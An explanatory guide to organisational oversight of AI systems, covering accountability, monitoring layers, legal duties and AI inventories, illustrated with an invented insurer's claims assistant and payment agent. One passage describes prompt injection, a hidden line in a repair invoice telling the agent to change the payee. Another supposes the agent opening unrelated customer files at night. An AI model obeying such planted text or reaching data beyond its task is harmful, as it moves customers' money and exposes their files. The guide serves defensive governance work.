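# Overseeing AI systems inside organisations: accountability, monitoring and the AI security skills gap

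## What oversight of AI inside an organisation means

Oversight of AI inside an organisation means knowing which AI systems it runs, deciding who is accountable for each, monitoring how they behave in use, and acting when one fails or is attacked. This work falls to technology companies, and also to hospitals that use AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, power companies that use it to balance electrical loads, and insurers that use it to price risk. Part of the work is a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk, once its duties for those systems begin to apply. The rest is ordinary management of software whose behaviour is unusually hard to predict.

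The example from here on is an imaginary insurer with invented figures. It has 2,000 staff and runs two AI systems. One, a claims assistant, scores 10,000 claims a week, and handlers consult the score when they settle a claim. The other, an AI agent, proposes 1,000 payment or account changes each working day, such as a refund or new bank details for a policyholder.

The claims assistant only produces a score, whereas an AI agent uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks. The insurer's agent can open a customer's file, look up the policy, compare the bank details and prepare the change. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a news report on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents that act much faster than people, use several tools in sequence and can open sensitive data. Many of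 them log in with an account that several users share or that belongs to somebody else. If the insurer's agent logs in with a claims handler's account, the payment log shows the handler's name, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the software prepared the change. The agent only proposes changes, so a person can still refuse them. But over an eight-hour day a proposal arrives about every 29 seconds, and a single approver would have little time to check each one.

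The insurer should test both systems thoroughly before switching them on, but testing cannot replace monitoring them in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. One clean test run is therefore weak evidence about the next thousand. Test results also become a poor guide when conditions change, a problem that engineers call drift. After a bad winter, for example, the insurer receives claims unlike those in its test set. The agent's tests also differ from its job because an error in a test environment changes a dummy account, while the same error in service moves a customer's money.

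### A working definition

Lawyers, engineers and psychologists have written about human oversight without agreeing on what it is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, which grew out of a week-long research seminar in 2025, one or more people monitor the system and its outputs, and intervene when their professional judgement, a set criterion or the law requires it.

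The word "sufficiently" in the definition implies that somebody has to decide how much risk may remain. "Specific" ties oversight to a use rather than a piece of software, so if the insurer used one language model both to score claims and to draft its staff newsletter, it would need quite different oversight for each.

Oversight is *deliberate* when the organisation assigns it. Gaube and colleagues require the organisation to designate particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Claims handlers who happen to notice strange scores are useful, but on this definition they are not overseers until the insurer gives them the job.

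Oversight is also usually *distributed*. An operator may check individual outputs while a domain expert takes the borderline cases, developers study behaviour over months, and a compliance officer monitors exchanges between operators and developers. When Gaube and colleagues applied their own planning template to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility, because each could assume that the other was checking. The exercise did not measure how often this leads to harm. The same problem could arise at the insurer if the claims and finance departments each believe that the other checks new bank details.

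To *monitor* is to compare what the system does with some benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a problem of detecting signals, and they set three conditions for success:

- The overseer must have the right information. A handler who sees a score of 80 without the usual range for similar claims has little to go on.
- The overseer must be able to notice it. A warning on the ninth tab of a dashboard is available in principle and useless in practice.
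- The overseer must read it correctly. A jump in high scores from one coastal town may point to a fault in the assistant, or to a storm.

To *intervene* is to act on what monitoring reveals. Interventions range from correcting one output to redesigning the system, and include halting a process or escalating a decision. Overseers must understand enough to see when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Gaube and colleagues also require that they be willing to act, a condition that tends to get too little attention. If a supervisor at the insurer stops the agent, staff must prepare 1,000 changes a day by hand until it returns, so even a supervisor with full authority to stop it may have good reason to delay.

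The last element, *effective*, is the most demanding because it refers to results. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways to achieve this, from easiest to hardest. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, a person overrides wrong outputs and keeps right ones well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

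Requiring oversight to reduce harm is a stricter test than many organisations apply to themselves. An insurer could appoint ten reviewers, train them and give them a stop button, and they might still approve everything. Their work would be deliberate and distributed but have no effect on risk, and experiments on human review give some reason to expect this outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Their test is also hard to apply, because the insurer needs to estimate how much harm would have occurred without oversight, and few organisations would run a payments agent unsupervised to find out.

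### Three layers

Even a good reviewer sees only one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight, which they illustrate with hospital radiology.

*Real-time oversight* means checking and correcting individual outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist reads an AI-generated report on one patient and corrects an error.

*Systemic oversight* means responding to patterns across many cases by changing the system or how people work with it. For example, a system designer tracks a model's performance over time, sees it drift and retrains the model.

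*Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital compliance officer uses reports from patients to order an AI model retrained. They describe this layer as real-time monitoring, but that doesn't fit their example well, since complaints accumulate over weeks. It seems better to distinguish compliance oversight from the other layers by its purpose and to say that its speed varies.

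The layers catch different failures. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant scores claims from one group of customers slightly too high. A handler who settles forty claims a day has almost no chance of noticing, because each score looks plausible by itself. An analyst with a quarter's worth of scores may see the pattern in an afternoon, but reviews them far too late to stop a payment to a fraudster. Much therefore depends on communication between the layers. The handler needs somewhere to report a run of odd scores, and the analyst needs a way to warn the handlers.

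One person may hold several of these roles. The radiologist who uses the diagnostic software can also be the overseer who corrects it and the colleague who reports the pattern upwards. Gaube and colleagues concede that people may be unable to oversee a system in real time when many AI components interact, and that before the system goes into service, the organisation may have to limit what it can do.

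### Who does the work

If the insurer buys its claims assistant from a software company, that company is the *provider*, because it develops or supplies the system. The insurer, which uses the system in its own work, is the *deployer*. The AI Act uses both words in roughly this sense. An organisation that builds an AI system for its own use is both.

The distinction matters because each side sees and controls different things. The provider can retrain the model but may never see a claim. The deployer sees the claims, the customers and the complaints, and usually cannot touch the model. It can do other things. In the radiology example of Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee limits the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. A deployer that wants more than this, such as a retrained model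 by a certain date, depends on its contract and on the provider's goodwill. The boundary is not fully settled even among specialists. After a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, NIST listed clearer responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.)

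The deployer needs to divide the work again among its own staff. Banks and insurers have long used a scheme called the *three lines*. The first line is the people who run a system and manage its daily risks, which at the insurer means the claims department. The second is the risk managers, compliance officers and security staff, who set the controls and check that the claims department follows them. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the whole arrangement works.

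The scheme exists to separate some of the people who judge a system from those who benefit from running it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. A claims manager with such a target has a motive to leave the agent running while its error rate rises. A risk officer without the target has less reason to do so, and an auditor who neither runs the agent nor designed its controls has little to lose by calling those controls weak.

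Oversight can be classified by layer, meaning what an overseer watches and can change, or by line, meaning how far that person stands from the daily running of the system. The handler who corrects a score carries out real-time oversight from within the first line. The analyst who studies a quarter's scores may also work in the claims department, or may work in the risk team. The analyst may instead work for the provider, and so fall outside the insurer's lines.

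### Three security tasks that people confuse

"AI security" can mean protecting the organisation's own AI, using AI to defend the organisation, or withstanding attackers who use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) label these Secure, Defend and Thwart in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. The profile adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, for organisations that build or buy AI.

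*Secure* covers AI systems and the data, infrastructure and suppliers behind them. Megas and colleagues' examples include insurers that use AI to determine risk and premiums. For the imaginary insurer, a typical Secure problem is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads. A fraudster might hide a line in a scanned repair invoice telling the agent to change the payee.

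*Defend* covers the use of AI by the organisation's own security team. AI tools can pick out real threats from large volumes of alerts and suggest what to do during an attack. Megas and colleagues add that organisations will need to keep judging whether such tools are mature enough for their needs.

*Thwart* concerns attackers' use of AI, so it applies even to organisations that use no AI themselves. Attackers can use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, find weaknesses in software and move faster than defenders are used to. The remedy is largely cyber resilience, meaning the ability to keep essential services running through an attack and to restore them afterwards.

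A board that confuses the three tasks can spend money in the wrong place. If the insurer buys an AI tool to sort security alerts, it improves its defences, but the hidden line is still in the invoice and the insurer has one more AI system to protect. The tasks do support one another. Megas and colleagues observe that AI-enabled defences work better when the AI systems are themselves well secured, and that knowing attackers' methods helps an organisation decide what to strengthen. The distinction also matters when interpreting surveys of "AI security skills", since a respondent may have any of the three tasks in mind.

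The profile is unfinished. Megas and colleagues published it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held three further working sessions in April and May 2026, and in November 2026 its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order applies the new term to the same technologies that the existing legal definition of AI covers. An organisation can use the three labels now, but it should expect the detailed recommendations beneath them to change.

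Megas and colleagues also leave out everything beyond cybersecurity, including much of oversight. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* points out that a system may be well protected against attack and still do damage by giving wrong answers, making bad decisions or doing something nobody intended. The insurer's agent could propose a refund to the wrong customer, and a tired approver could let it through, without any attacker being involved.

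## Deciding who is accountable

If the tired approver lets that refund through, several people have contributed to the mistake. The approver clicked the button, the head of payments decided how many proposals each approver would handle, the technology department connected the agent to the payment system, and the board wanted the savings. Unless the insurer has decided beforehand who is accountable for which decision, each of them can blame the others. The approver is in the worst position, because only the approver's name is in the payment log.

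A person who is accountable for a decision has to explain it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Accountability is much harder to share than the work behind a decision. If two people are both accountable for a check, each may assume that the other has done it, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. The usual advice is therefore to name one person for each decision, with a chain of named people from the board down to the person who monitors the system.

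### From the board to the overseer

The board decides how far the company will rely on AI and how much loss it will tolerate. At the insurer, it might accept ten wrong payments a quarter from the agent. With 1,000 proposals a day and about 63 working days in a quarter, that is roughly one wrong payment per 6,300 proposals. To judge whether the company is staying within these limits, the board needs the number of wrong payments, the serious complaints, and an account of what would happen if the supplier failed. It also needs somebody other than the supplier to explain how the agent can go wrong.

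Many boards are not yet well placed to do this, judging by a review in Australia. In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension trustees, examined how selected large firms of all three kinds used AI. In a letter to every firm it regulates, APRA (2026) reported strong interest among boards in productivity and customer experience, but said many were "still developing the technical literacy required to provide effective challenge". It also found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look hard enough at unpredictable model behaviour or the effect of AI on critical operations.

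Unlike most organisations that publish on this subject, APRA has no software or consultancy to sell. Its review is still hard to generalise from, because APRA chose the firms, all of them large, and did not publish how many there were or how many boards it meant by "many". The review is good evidence that the weakness exists in companies that can afford expert advice, but it does not show how common the weakness is elsewhere.

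APRA expects a board, at a minimum, to understand AI well enough to set direction and challenge management. The board should also oversee an AI strategy that fits the company's risk appetite, with monitoring that extends to suppliers and clear triggers for action when a system goes wrong. In *APRA's AI letter*, Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Clayton Utz conclude that board training must be structured, assessable and independent of vendors. This goes further than APRA's own wording, though independence from vendors follows from APRA's findings.

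A board can order management to withdraw a system, but it may meet only every month or two, so in practice it controls fast failures by setting triggers in advance. If the insurer's board has decided that the agent must stop after an eleventh wrong payment in a quarter, nobody has to call a meeting when that happens.

Below the board, the accountable executive decides whether a system enters service, whether it may take on a new kind of work and when it retires. The executive also settles disputes, such as when the claims department wants to keep a system running and the risk team wants it off. These decisions require two independent reports, one from the manager who runs the system and one from the risk team. The executive must be able to stop any AI system in the company, including one that a more powerful colleague relies on to meet targets. Alspach (2026), in *Every Company Now Needs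 An AI Risk Officer*, quotes Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture, who argues that boards should ask whether somebody is specifically assigned to look at these risks daily and report to them regularly. Accenture sells services of this kind, but boards can ask the question without buying them.

The system owner is accountable for one system throughout its life. The job is easiest to neglect at the end, when the project team has moved on. Among the firms it reviewed, APRA found weak controls over monitoring after deployment, system changes and decommissioning. It now expects firms to assign ownership from design to decommissioning. For the payment agent, the owner decides how many approvers work each shift and which changes need a second signature. The owner needs to know the error rate, how long approvers spend on each proposal, and when the supplier changes the model.

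The system owner should be able to pause the agent immediately, without asking anyone. But if preparing each change by hand takes six minutes, a day's changes take 100 hours of work and need about thirteen people. An owner who cannot call on that many people will hesitate to pause the agent. This is part of the reason APRA expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations. The fallback keeps the service running, which also makes it practical for the owner to pause the agent.

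The overseer's decisions are smaller and far more frequent. An approver at the insurer accepts or refuses one proposed change at a time, and needs to see the old bank details, the new ones and the document that prompted the change. The approver should also be able to pause the whole queue and call the system owner, for example when the same odd account number appears in four proposals in a row.

The risk and security teams are outside this line of command. The risk team sets the checks a system must pass and the limits it must stay within, and it should be able to block a launch or order a stop when the system breaches a limit. The security team decides how the agent logs in, and it should be able to revoke that access when it suspects an attack. Both teams need data straight from the system's logs, because the claims department's summaries will tend to favour the department. Internal audit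 can't order a stop, but it reports weak controls to the board, which can. These arrangements depend on risk staff and auditors understanding the systems, and APRA found that many lacked the skills.

### Which executive should answer

Companies have not agreed on who the accountable executive should be. PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries for its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). Asked where accountability for AI governance and risk sits, 29% of the chief executives and the security and risk leaders named the chief information officer, the chief technology officer or the technology function. Another 26% named a dedicated AI leader or AI function, and 17% named the chief information security officer (CISO) or the cyber function. The remaining 28% gave some other answer or none.

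These percentages describe only part of the sample, so they rest on fewer than 3,934 people. PwC also sells advice on the matter, and calls managed services essential in the same report, so it could profit from the finding that organisations have not settled who is in charge. I would still not discard the figures, because a second survey with a different sponsor found a similar spread.

*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) by the security advisory company IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. In companies with revenue under $1 billion, the CISO most often held primary accountability for AI governance (26%), followed by the chief information officer (20%). In companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer (38%), with the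 CISO at 11%. In the largest companies, it was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), followed by the chief information officer (18%) and the CISO (7%).

Only 73 of the CISOs worked for companies in the largest group, so the AI officer's lead over the information officer there is about three people and could be due to chance. The fall in the CISO's share from 26% to 7% is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. One likely explanation is that small companies have few senior managers who know about software risks, and the CISO is one of them. In each group, between 15% and 19% of CISOs reported that no single executive was accountable. The sponsors have an interest here too, because a recruiter earns money when companies create senior posts.

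#### The technology chief

The main argument for making the technology chief accountable is control. This executive already runs the systems the AI connects to, manages the suppliers' contracts and has engineers on call at night. If the insurer's AI agent starts to go wrong, the technology chief can have it shut down within minutes.

However, companies usually judge technology chiefs by what they deliver. An executive who promised the board an AI agent by the spring would find it hard to tell them in the summer that it should never have gone live. Technology chiefs may also treat AI like familiar software. APRA criticises a tendency to regard AI risk as "just another technology", which overlooks bias, privacy and changes in how models behave. A technology chief may know that a claims assistant has run without interruption for a year but not that it scores one group of customers unfairly.

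#### The dedicated AI head

A head of AI can give the subject full attention and follow it across departments, which matters more in organisations with many AI systems. The post is becoming common. According to Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of the PwC survey, 33% of chief executives and security and risk leaders have already appointed someone to a dedicated AI role. Only 26% of the same group place accountability with an AI leader or function, so at least 7% have the post but put accountability elsewhere.

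A head of AI may also lack the authority the title implies. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* describes an IBM survey of 1,667 senior AI leaders, 100 of them in the UK. Only 16% of the UK group reported full authority over AI investment decisions, and one in ten reported total control over workforce strategy. An AI head who cannot reallocate money or staff will struggle to pay for the thirteen people who replace the agent.

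AI heads may also be too keen on AI. In the same survey, 77% of the UK leaders thought risk, governance and compliance processes slowed AI work, and 73% felt their AI programmes risked falling behind competitors'. They may be right on both counts. But a company that makes such a person accountable for risk is relying on an enthusiast to restrain AI work, and it will need a strong risk officer working alongside them.

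#### The security chief

A CISO's job is to anticipate failures. CISOs can cut off a system's access, many run a team that monitors for problems around the clock, and their pay doesn't depend on how many AI projects launch. For a small company worried mainly about prompt injection or leaked data, making the CISO accountable for AI systems may well be the best choice.

One problem with making the CISO accountable for all AI risk is that much of what goes wrong with AI, such as an unfair claims score, involves no attacker. The CISO would also lose some independence, because the security team would be checking systems its own chief is accountable for.

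Large companies seem to be dividing the work instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* reports from the IANS data that 65% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more have a head of AI security, comprising 18% with a dedicated post and 47% where that person also holds another leadership role. The post covers protecting AI systems, but does not settle who is accountable when a well-protected system makes a bad decision.

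#### The committee

No single executive understands claims, law, software and security equally well, so it is sensible for a committee to examine a proposed system. The committee can force the claims manager to hear from the privacy lawyer before launch. Its members can also warn each other about risks that look minor from any one department.

Committees are slow to act, and their members can always say that the committee decided. If the payment agent fails at two in the morning, it is better for one person to have the authority to respond than for seven to share it equally. A committee works better as an adviser to an executive who makes the decision and signs it. Boards have been slow to set up their own AI committees. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 43% to 48% of companies in the IANS survey, depending on company size, had no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

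#### Choosing between them

None of these surveys compared how often AI systems failed under each arrangement, so the choice depends on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The closest evidence is an IBM finding, reported by ITPro, that the fifth of AI leaders whose projects gave the best results were almost four times as likely as the others to be able to adjust or pause a system in progress without major disruption. But IBM selected this group by business results, not safety, and these leaders may be able to pause systems because they have well-built systems and spare staff, regardless of who is in charge. IBM also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI and consulting.

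I think the accountable person's title matters less than whether they can stop a system, whether their bonus depends only on launching it, and whether they hear about harm to customers as well as software faults. The imaginary insurer has two AI systems and does not need a chief AI officer. Its best candidate is the chief operating officer, who oversees both the claims and technology departments. But the chief operating officer also has delivery targets, so the chief risk officer needs an independent right to stop a system and to go directly to the board.

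### Whom the law names

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on organisations, so the deployer in this case is the insurance company itself. Articles 4 and 26, the most relevant here, leave the company to decide which manager is accountable for compliance.

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly. It covers every deployer, whatever the risk of the system, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU rewrote it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The old wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must take measures to support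 the development of literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. In the recitals, the EU cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial online guide, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the words "to their best extent" already made the old duty partly one of effort. In practice, the insurer should record what training it gave, to whom and why. The insurer must take into account what staff already know, how they will use the system and which people it affects, so someone who approves bank details needs different training from someone who drafts newsletters.

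Article 26 applies only to deployers of high-risk systems and comes closest to naming individuals. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it without undue delay and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The company may otherwise organise its resources as it likes, but it cannot comply with the duty to suspend unless somebody on its staff has the power to do so.

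The Omnibus postponed the start of Article 26 without changing its wording. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and certain kinds of insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original dates, which older guidance gives, were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A system already in service when its date arrives falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

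The insurer's claims assistant and payment agent may both fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the boundaries of the high-risk category and invited comments until 23 June (Lehtmets, 2026, *The Commission just told insurers how high-risk AI will be classified*). The law firm William Fry reads the draft as excluding systems used solely for distinct functions such as claims management. On that reading, Article 26 applies to neither system. If the insurer began using claims scores to set health insurance prices, the system producing them would no longer be used solely for claims management, and the insurer would have to reassess its classification.

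An insurer or other financial institution that already complies with EU rules on internal governance thereby meets the general duty to monitor a high-risk AI system, according to the European Commission. It must still assign competent people to oversee the system.

Other laws make more senior people accountable. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology risk in general and has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body, in practice the board, ultimate responsibility for managing that risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date. An AI agent connected to an insurer's payment system is part of the insurer's technology, so its directors are accountable for the agent under DORA whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk.

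The NIS2 Directive of 2022 similarly makes management accountable for cybersecurity in sectors such as energy and health. Under Article 20, management bodies must approve and oversee measures against cyber risk and take training, and EU countries must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches of the rules. A power company's directors could therefore face questions about an attack on the AI that balances its loads. Because NIS2 is a directive, the details depend on each country's legislation.

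The UK goes furthest in making named people responsible. Under its Senior Managers regime for financial firms, regulators approve the holders of specified senior posts, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that post could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The posts include a chief operations function, whose holder is responsible for internal operations and technology. A British insurer that makes its operating officer accountable for AI would be building on a duty that person probably already has.

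In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told each US federal agency to designate a Chief AI Officer and told the larger agencies to convene an AI governance board as well. The memorandum does not bind private companies, but it is a useful model for those that want the breadth of a committee while keeping it clear who decides.

These laws differ in their penalties and scope, and lawmakers keep amending them, as the AI Act's new dates show. None of them specifies which manager at the insurer should be accountable for the payment agent day to day.

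### The insurer's payment agent

The insurer can settle that with a one-page table. The one below includes names, invented here, because it is easy to overlook that a post is vacant or its holder is on leave when only the title is listed.

| Decision | Who is accountable | What they need to see | Their power to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many wrong payments the company will tolerate | Judith Marsh, chair of the board's risk committee | Quarterly count of wrong payments, complaints, money recovered | Can have the board order its withdrawal |
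| Whether the agent enters service, takes on new work or retires | Peter Lowe, chief operating officer and accountable executive | Test results, the system owner's report, the risk officer's separate opinion | Can stop it at any time |
| How many proposals each approver handles, and how staff cope when the agent is off | Karen Stead, head of payments and system owner | Error rate, seconds spent per approval, supplier's notices of changes | Can pause it at once, without permission |
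| Whether a particular change goes ahead | The approver who handles it | Old and new bank details, the document behind the request | Can refuse the change and pause the queue |
| Which checks and limits apply to the agent | Alan Birch, chief risk officer | The agent's own logs, results of spot checks | Can order a stop when it breaches a limit |
| How the agent logs in, and what it can reach | Nina Hobbs, CISO | Record of accounts, access and unusual activity | Can revoke its access |
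| Whether to switch it off in office hours | Karen Stead | Alerts from approvers, risk and security | Can switch it off |
| Whether to switch it off at night or at weekends | The duty operations manager named on that night's rota | Alerts, and one page of instructions | Can switch it off alone and explain in the morning |
| Whether to switch it back on | Peter Lowe | Cause of the stop, the repair, the risk officer's opinion | Can keep it off |

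Several people in the table can stop the agent, but only one of them at a time is accountable for failing to stop it. Stead is accountable during the day and the duty manager at night. Restarting the agent is deliberately harder because only Lowe can allow it, so a claims manager with a backlog cannot turn it back on alone.

The night arrangement needs the most thought. Suppose the insurer leaves the agent running after the approvers go home, so that it can read the evening's post and have proposals ready at eight. No money should move, because nobody is there to approve payments. At two in the morning, the agent starts opening hundreds of customer files unrelated to any request. This could be a harmless fault or an attack. If it is harmless, switching the agent off means only that fewer proposals will be waiting for the approvers, but waiting for Stead to wake up during an attack would give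 the agent up to six more hours with the files. The duty manager should therefore stop the agent without waiting for Stead, and the first line of the instructions should say so.

The duty manager also needs to be able to switch the agent off without Stead's account and without waiting for the supplier's help desk to open at nine. If the insurer cannot put a suitable person on the rota every night, it should set the agent to shut down at six in the evening and accept the slower start.

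This table may seem long for one agent, and half as many rows would be enough for the claims assistant. Even in a small company, I'd keep separate rows for workload, night-time and restarting, because people tend to make those decisions by default and then forget they made them.

### Blame without power

Some critics would object that a table like this gives the company somebody to blame. An approver with 29 seconds for each change cannot check it properly, but the approver's name is still in the log. The company can tell a regulator that a trained person authorised every payment, and then discipline that person. Because senior managers write the table and junior staff appear in it, the managers have an incentive to pass accountability down and keep the authority for themselves.

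This is a serious objection, and it applies to senior staff too. The AI leaders in IBM's survey who lacked full authority over investment could be in the same position. A chief AI officer who asked for more approvers, did not get them and then had to explain a bad payment to the board would have good reason to feel unfairly treated.

Leaving people unnamed would not protect them, though, because when no one has decided who answers for a failure, investigators start with the last person to touch the transaction, the approver. The table at least records that somebody else chose the workload. If a wrong refund passes because each approver had only 29 seconds, Stead answers for that workload. If Stead asked for more staff and Lowe refused, Lowe answers for the refusal. The approver should answer only for carelessness that a person with enough time, information and training would have avoided.

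The people named in the table must be able to use the powers listed in its last column. The AI Act similarly requires that overseers of high-risk systems have authority and support as well as training. The insurer could adopt the same rule for its payment agent without waiting for a law to apply. Anyone offered a role in the table should be able to refuse it in writing if they lack the time or the means, and the refusal should go to the risk officer as well as their own manager. Nobody should lose pay or standing for stopping the agent in good faith, even if nothing turns out to be wrong. The insurer can check whether approvers feel free to do this by counting how often they have paused the queue in the past year and asking what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has ever paused it, either the agent has rarely needed stopping or the approvers don't believe they are allowed to stop it.

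These measures do not fully solve the problem. After a large loss, the people with the most to lose will argue about what the table meant, and they will usually have better legal representation than an approver. The surveys have not established that naming people reduces harm, but doing so has a more modest benefit. If a company writes down who can stop the agent and finds that the person it means to blame is not on the list, it can correct this before anything goes wrong.

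## Recording the AI in use and limiting what it can reach

The insurer can give its payment agent an owner, limits and a night rota only because its managers know it exists. They know about two AI systems, but a thorough search would probably find others, such as automatic call summaries that a supplier added to the call-centre software in the spring, a chatbot that someone in marketing uses to draft the staff newsletter, and AI subscriptions that a dozen claims handlers pay for themselves. Nobody is accountable for these or has checked what customer data goes into them.

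The remedy is an AI inventory, a maintained record of the organisation's AI systems, their uses, owners, suppliers and access rights. Financial regulators have begun to expect one. APRA includes an inventory of AI tools and uses among its minimum expectations. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The first requirements, on oversight and risk management, take effect a year later. The consultation draft called for a complete and up-to-date inventory that includes third-party AI, according to Waystone's *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

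### Building the inventory

One person should keep the inventory, because a record soon goes out of date when everyone shares responsibility for it. The Australian government's National AI Centre advises organisations to appoint an administrator in its *AI systems register template* (2025). AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI System Inventory* suggests starting with a simple spreadsheet and asking for little information. If the form is long, departments will avoid declaring minor tools, such as one used for newsletters.

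The administrator then needs a rule for what counts as AI. Otherwise the claims department may leave out a fraud model it has used for ten years, on the grounds that nobody called it AI when the company bought it. With the rule settled, the administrator can search four sources, each of which misses something:

- Purchasing records and expense claims show what the company and its staff have paid for. They miss free tools.
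- Network and login data show which AI services company devices have contacted. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends checking outgoing network traffic, browser data and the logs of the company's central login system. None of these covers a personal phone on a mobile network.
- Staff declarations reveal what people use a tool for, which a network log rarely does. They depend on trust, so the insurer might promise not to discipline anyone for a use declared in the first month.
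- Existing software may have gained AI features since the insurer bought it. These can appear without a new purchase or any unusual traffic, so the administrator has to ask each supplier and read the release notes.

The results are worth comparing. If an AI service appears in the network data but the insurer has no record of buying it, staff are probably using a free version. If a department pays for forty licences but only six people log in, the insurer can save some money by buying fewer.

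Templates differ in the fields they include. The *AI register template* (2026), a later Australian government version, opens with the system's name and version, the person accountable for it and its status. The National AI Centre's 2025 template also has fields for the data the system uses, the people it may affect and the date of registration. InfoGovANZ's *AI and IG Governance Checklist* (2025) adds suppliers, a risk rating and links to approvals and impact assessments. For an AI agent, the entry should also name the account it uses and list what that account can reach, because that access largely determines how much damage the agent could do.

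Here is a completed entry for the insurer's payment agent, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Payment change agent, release 3.2 |
| Status | In service since 12 January 2026 |
| System owner | Karen Stead, head of payments |
| Accountable executive | Peter Lowe, chief operating officer |
| Purpose | Prepares refunds and changes of bank details for a person to approve |
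| Uses not permitted | Approving or sending payments; writing to customers |
| People affected | Policyholders, and repairers who send invoices |
| Data it reads | Customer files, policies, bank details, incoming post |
| Suppliers | The agent's vendor, the developer of the language model inside it, the cloud host |
| Account and access | Its own account; reads the file for an open request; writes only to the approval queue |
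| Limits | €500 for a refund with one approver; €60,000 in refunds a day; 200 customer files an hour |
| Risk rank | High |
| Linked records | Test results, impact assessment, launch approval, supplier contract |
| Last review and next review | 1 September 2026; 1 December 2026 |

The supplier row is likely to take longest to complete. The insurer has a contract with one vendor, but the agent depends on at least two other companies, and the vendor may replace either without much publicity.

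With an entry like this, a risk officer who hears of a fault in a particular language model can find out in minutes which of the insurer's systems use it. The entry doesn't establish that the agent is safe, and *AI register template* warns that a register should not replace impact assessments and risk management.

Stead should update the entry before the agent takes on a new kind of work, gains a new data source, tool or permission, or moves to a new model version. The entry also needs updating when the agent's owner or supplier changes, when an incident occurs, and when the agent is retired. InfoGovANZ recommends a review at least once a year and before any major system change. A yearly review may be enough for a newsletter tool but too infrequent for an agent, because somebody can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon.

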